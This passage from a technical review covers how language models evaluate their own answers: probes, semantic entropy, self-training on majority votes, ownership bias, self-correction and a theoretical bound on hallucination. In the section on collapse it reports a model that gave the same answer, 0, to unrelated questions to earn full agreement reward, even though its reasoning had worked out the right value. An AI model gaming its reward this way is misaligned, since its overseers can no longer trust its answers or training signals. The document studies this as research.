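The researchers then tested how well several methods separate right answers from each kind of error. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over four models and two question sets.

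| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe combined with a probe of another model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy could not identify self-consistent errors, because the sampled answers for these errors all have the same meaning, while those for some correct answers vary in meaning. P(True) performed better than chance, so the model must have judged its answers using some information that was not apparent from the samples. The probes performed best, but training them requires answers labeled correct or incorrect.

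A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, adding a probe of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845, and using a 70-billion-parameter Llama instead raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination did not use Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states.

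### Recall that leads to a wrong answer

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined models' internals to find out why self-evaluation misses some errors. They distinguish associated hallucinations, which draw on links learned from training text, from unassociated ones, which don't. For example, a model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago" because its training text links him strongly to that city. If asked the same about Brenda Johnston, a name it has learned little about, it may answer "Portland" without any such link.

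Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To classify a wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model begins its answer, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as an associated hallucination, and otherwise as an unassociated one. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

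The hidden states for associated hallucinations largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while the states for unassociated ones formed a separate cluster. The researchers then measured how well different signals separated Llama's correct answers from each kind of error:

| Signal | AUROC, unassociated | AUROC, associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
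| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Views of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and much less whether the result is true. Their way of sorting errors favors this conclusion, because it classifies errors as associated hallucinations when they depend on the person's name as strongly as correct answers do. But associated hallucinations and correct answers also responded alike when the researchers corrupted parts of the computation they hadn't used for sorting. The probe still distinguished the two better than chance, so the overlap isn't complete.

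Associated hallucinations were most common for famous people. They made up roughly 1% of errors about the least-viewed group of people and 29% of errors about the most-viewed group. Users probably ask about famous people more often, so they may see these errors more often than the overall counts suggest.

Training the model to refuse did little to prevent associated hallucinations. The researchers trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, which was no higher than the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. Training directly on associated hallucinations raised their refusal rate only to 33%.

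Cheang and colleagues therefore recommend outside checks, such as comparing answers with retrieved documents. They tested only two fairly small models and did not test P(True) or stated confidence, so it is unclear how much using a larger model or asking the model directly about its answer would help.

### When a wrong answer wins the vote

An undetected error can grow if a model trains on its own judgments. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, saying "Sydney" eight times and "Canberra" twice. Sampling agreement gives "Sydney" a confidence of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.2. Pairing each "Sydney" answer with each "Canberra" answer produces 16 preference pairs, all of which train the model to prefer "Sydney".

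He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when a model repeats this process with reinforcement learning. In each round, the most common answer earns 1 point and every other answer earns 0, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. If $p$ is the probability of the most common answer, the best model for that round gives it the probability

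$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, the probability of "Sydney" would rise from 0.80 to 0.92, 0.97 and 0.99 over three rounds. The chance that ten samples include "Canberra" at least once would fall from 89% to 12%, so the right answer would gradually disappear from the training data. An actual training step raises the probability of "Sydney" by less, but it still raises it as long as "Sydney" keeps winning the vote. If "Canberra" had won eight of the ten votes, the same process would have made the model reliably right.

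Training on votes also makes sampling agreement useless as a measure of confidence. Once all of a model's samples agree on every question, agreement has an AUROC of 0.5 and an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to the model's error rate.

P(True) can prevent this only if the model judges answers using knowledge it did not use to produce them. For example, a model may have learned that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, yet answer "Sydney" because it associates Australia more strongly with that city. If the evaluator uses the fact about parliament, it might score "Canberra" 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.4. With the top 30% of answers preferred, 14 pairs would favor "Canberra" and the other seven would be ties. If the evaluator instead relies on the same association as the generator, "Sydney" gets the higher score, and all six pairs that aren't ties favor it.

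Zhang and colleagues' method, Self-Knowledge Tuning, partly protects against errors that reinforce themselves in this way. It uses reference answers, so it can teach the evaluator to reject mistakes that the model repeats, at least on questions similar to those in the training data. It also trains the generator on one fixed batch of its own answers, so a wrong label can't feed into new labels.

### Early gains and later collapse

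Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes. For each math problem, the model wrote 32 solutions, and every solution with the most common final answer earned a reward. They tested the model on competition problems outside the training data and compared it with a model trained on the correct answers.

At its best, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the original. On two of the three training sets, it matched the model trained on correct answers. On the hardest, DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while its reward for agreement jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

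This collapse can do more than reinforce mistakes, because a model can earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question, regardless of what it knows. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned full reward because all the model's samples agreed.

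He et al. found the same rise and fall with five rewards that a model can compute without reference answers. One was the majority vote, and the other four measured how certain the model was of its own text. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO and tried many settings. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each added token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetitive text. The decline was slowest with the majority vote and one of the certainty measures.

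The two groups found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

| Measure | Result | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training when accuracy on a small test set peaks | Keeps most of the gain | Yes, for about 1% of the problems |
| Take the votes from the original model and keep them fixed | Similar accuracy, more stable training | No |
| Train on the third of problems with the strongest majorities | No collapse in three passes through the data | No |
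| Train on 128 problems or fewer | No collapse in 600 steps, while 512 or more always led to one | No |

The third measure selects problems on which the model is most likely to be right. It would also select problems from a subject the model is confidently wrong about, so it does not protect against shared misconceptions. Shafayat and colleagues think small datasets are safe because the model's answers to each problem soon agree, leaving it nothing more to learn from the votes.

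The starting model also affects how soon collapse occurs. In He and colleagues' experiments, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, while a version with supervised fine-tuning lasted longer. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers.

He and colleagues had better results when the model checked its own solutions to a task that involved combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Finding such an expression takes a search, but checking one takes only arithmetic. Qwen models that judged their own solutions kept improving throughout training, although their judgments became less accurate for a while around step 200. The smallest base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. A version of it trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, starting above 60% accuracy and ending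 above 80%. Models can therefore improve through self-evaluation when checking is easier than answering. Checking is no easier for a question such as who someone's mother is, because the model has to recall the same fact either way.

### Why many wrong votes do little harm

The example with "Sydney" treats one question in isolation, but training changes parameters that all questions share. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, estimate that in a batch of 64 or more math problems, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems account for the rest. Wrong votes mostly cancel out if they push the model in unrelated directions, while correct votes push in a common direction and add up.

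To test this, the researchers measured the cosine between the change that majority votes would make to a model's parameters and the change that correct answers would make. The cosine is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After they corrected for sampling noise, it was about 1 for all five models. It depended much more on whether the errors had something in common than on how many there were. Randomly reversing 20% of the correct labels left it at about 1, but reversing the same share by a single rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29.

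They also trained Qwen3-4B on its own votes for 20 steps. On 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a separate test, the original model's most common answer was wrong. After training, it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as new samples alone would have produced. Training on correct answers still worked better, as results on all 500 problems in the test show:

| Training | Gain in accuracy of a single answer | Gain in accuracy of the most common of 64 answers |
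|---|---|---|
| Own votes | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Correct answers | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Votes brought nearly the same gain for single answers but only about a quarter of the gain for the majority answer. Most of the benefit came from making the model give its usual answer more often.

This result may not extend to factual questions. The researchers tested mathematics, where learning to solve one problem can help with another, whereas learning the capital of Canada doesn't help a model name the capital of Australia. Wilson and colleagues expect correct answers to matter most where the same misconception affects many questions. Their training run was also too short to show a late collapse, and nearly all the training experiments used Qwen models, which can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

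### Bias toward a model's own answers

Models can also be more confident in an answer just because it is presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* calls this "ownership bias". The researchers placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn of a chat, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer. They did this with all four options for each MMLU question, so most of the answers were wrong and the model had not freely chosen any of them.

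The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer appeared in the model's turn. The open-model figures are averages over six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

| Form of confidence | Open models: confidence | ECE | GPT-5.2: confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.076 | +0.077 |
| Stated percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.112 | +0.087 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.222 | +0.113 |

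The bias also appeared on open-ended MMLU questions, where the average increase in confidence ranged from 0.075 for P(True) to 0.196 for phrases. The role may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts for percentages also changed from "your answer" to "the answer".

Larger models had a smaller bias in P(True) in all three families, but the bias in stated percentages grew with size in the Qwen and Gemma models. The simplest remedy, which requires no training, is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking about it. Self-Eval does something similar by presenting a "proposed answer" without attributing it to the model.

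This bias should do little harm when a program ranks several answers by the same model, because the order stays the same if every answer gets the same boost. It matters more when a model compares its work with a person's, because the boost could lead it to prefer its own work even when the person's is better. A model could also make that mistake without any ownership bias if it doesn't know what makes the person's work better, since it will neither produce that quality nor recognize it. A more capable judge would help in that case, but hiding who wrote each piece would not.

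### Self-correction without outside feedback

To correct itself, a model has to detect a mistake and find a better answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models review and revise their answers without feedback on whether the answers were right. On a sample of grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

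Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, reports gains both with and without outside sources, but steadier gains with them. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models often recovered from errors that researchers planted in their reasoning, including some models without special training in reasoning. But planted errors are an easy case, because they conflict with what the model would otherwise have written. A model's own errors are harder to catch because they come from the same knowledge that it uses to check the answer.

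Tsui (2025) found that models correct errors in text from other sources that they leave uncorrected in their own output, according to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026). Adding the word "Wait" after the model's answer restored much of their ability to correct themselves. Tsui attributes the gap to training data that rarely shows anyone correcting a mistake. This kind of failure is therefore partly a habit that training can change, and some developers now use reinforcement learning to teach self-correction directly.

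More capable models aren't necessarily better at correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It attributes this to stronger models making "deeper" errors. This fits Tan, Sun and colleagues' finding that larger models make far fewer variable errors but still make consistent ones. The self-correction comparison covers only a few models, including the old GPT-3.5, so it can't establish a general trend.

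For current reasoning models, the best results come from using self-checks to withhold answers. Kalai and colleagues, for example, had each model abstain if its two answers to a question differed. That check can't catch an error that a model makes both times. Running a program or looking up a source can catch such an error, because the result doesn't depend on the model's own judgment.

### A lower bound on hallucination

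Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that some false statements are unavoidable for a certain kind of model. Their theorem is a forerunner of the 2025 result about birthdays. It makes three main assumptions:

1. The training text consists of $n$ independent documents, each with at most one fact, and all the facts are true.
2. Nothing in the training text makes one unseen claim more likely to be true than another.
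3. Plausible false claims far outnumber true ones.

Let $\widehat{MF}$ be the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other document. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

The reason is an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the documents contain a fact that appears only once, then about 20% of new documents will contain a fact the model hasn't seen. A model that imitates the text must therefore produce unseen claims about 20% of the time. Most unseen claims are false, and the model can't distinguish them from the true ones, so nearly all of these outputs are hallucinations. With a million documents and a million possible falsehoods for each fact, the lower bound on the hallucination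 rate is 0.20 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%, minus any miscalibration.

Here, "calibrated" means that claims the model generates with a given probability appear equally often, on average, in new text of the same kind. The word usually means that confidence matches the success rate. A model could invent a birthday, give it a confidence of 1/365, and be perfectly calibrated in that usual sense. The theorem therefore limits what a model can generate while imitating its training text, but not how well it can evaluate the result.

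A model can also avoid the bound by abstaining. If it replies "I don't know" where ordinary text would state a fact, it no longer imitates that text, so the miscalibration term grows and the lower bound can fall to zero. Kalai and Vempala suggest further training after pre-training for this reason, but the usual grading of models gives developers little incentive to train for abstention. Making the model larger doesn't lower the bound, which depends on the documents and not on the number of parameters. More text helps only if it repeats rare facts faster than it introduces new ones. Looking up a fact helps directly, because the model no longer relies on its training text alone.

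Self-evaluation is best at detecting errors about the facts the theorem covers, which a model had almost no chance to learn. In Cheang and colleagues' experiments, a probe separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93. Abstaining when confidence is low can therefore remove many of the errors that the theorem predicts. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that makes no errors about facts that appear often in the training text, such as the capital of Australia. But when a model does make such an error, its confidence is much less likely to be low.
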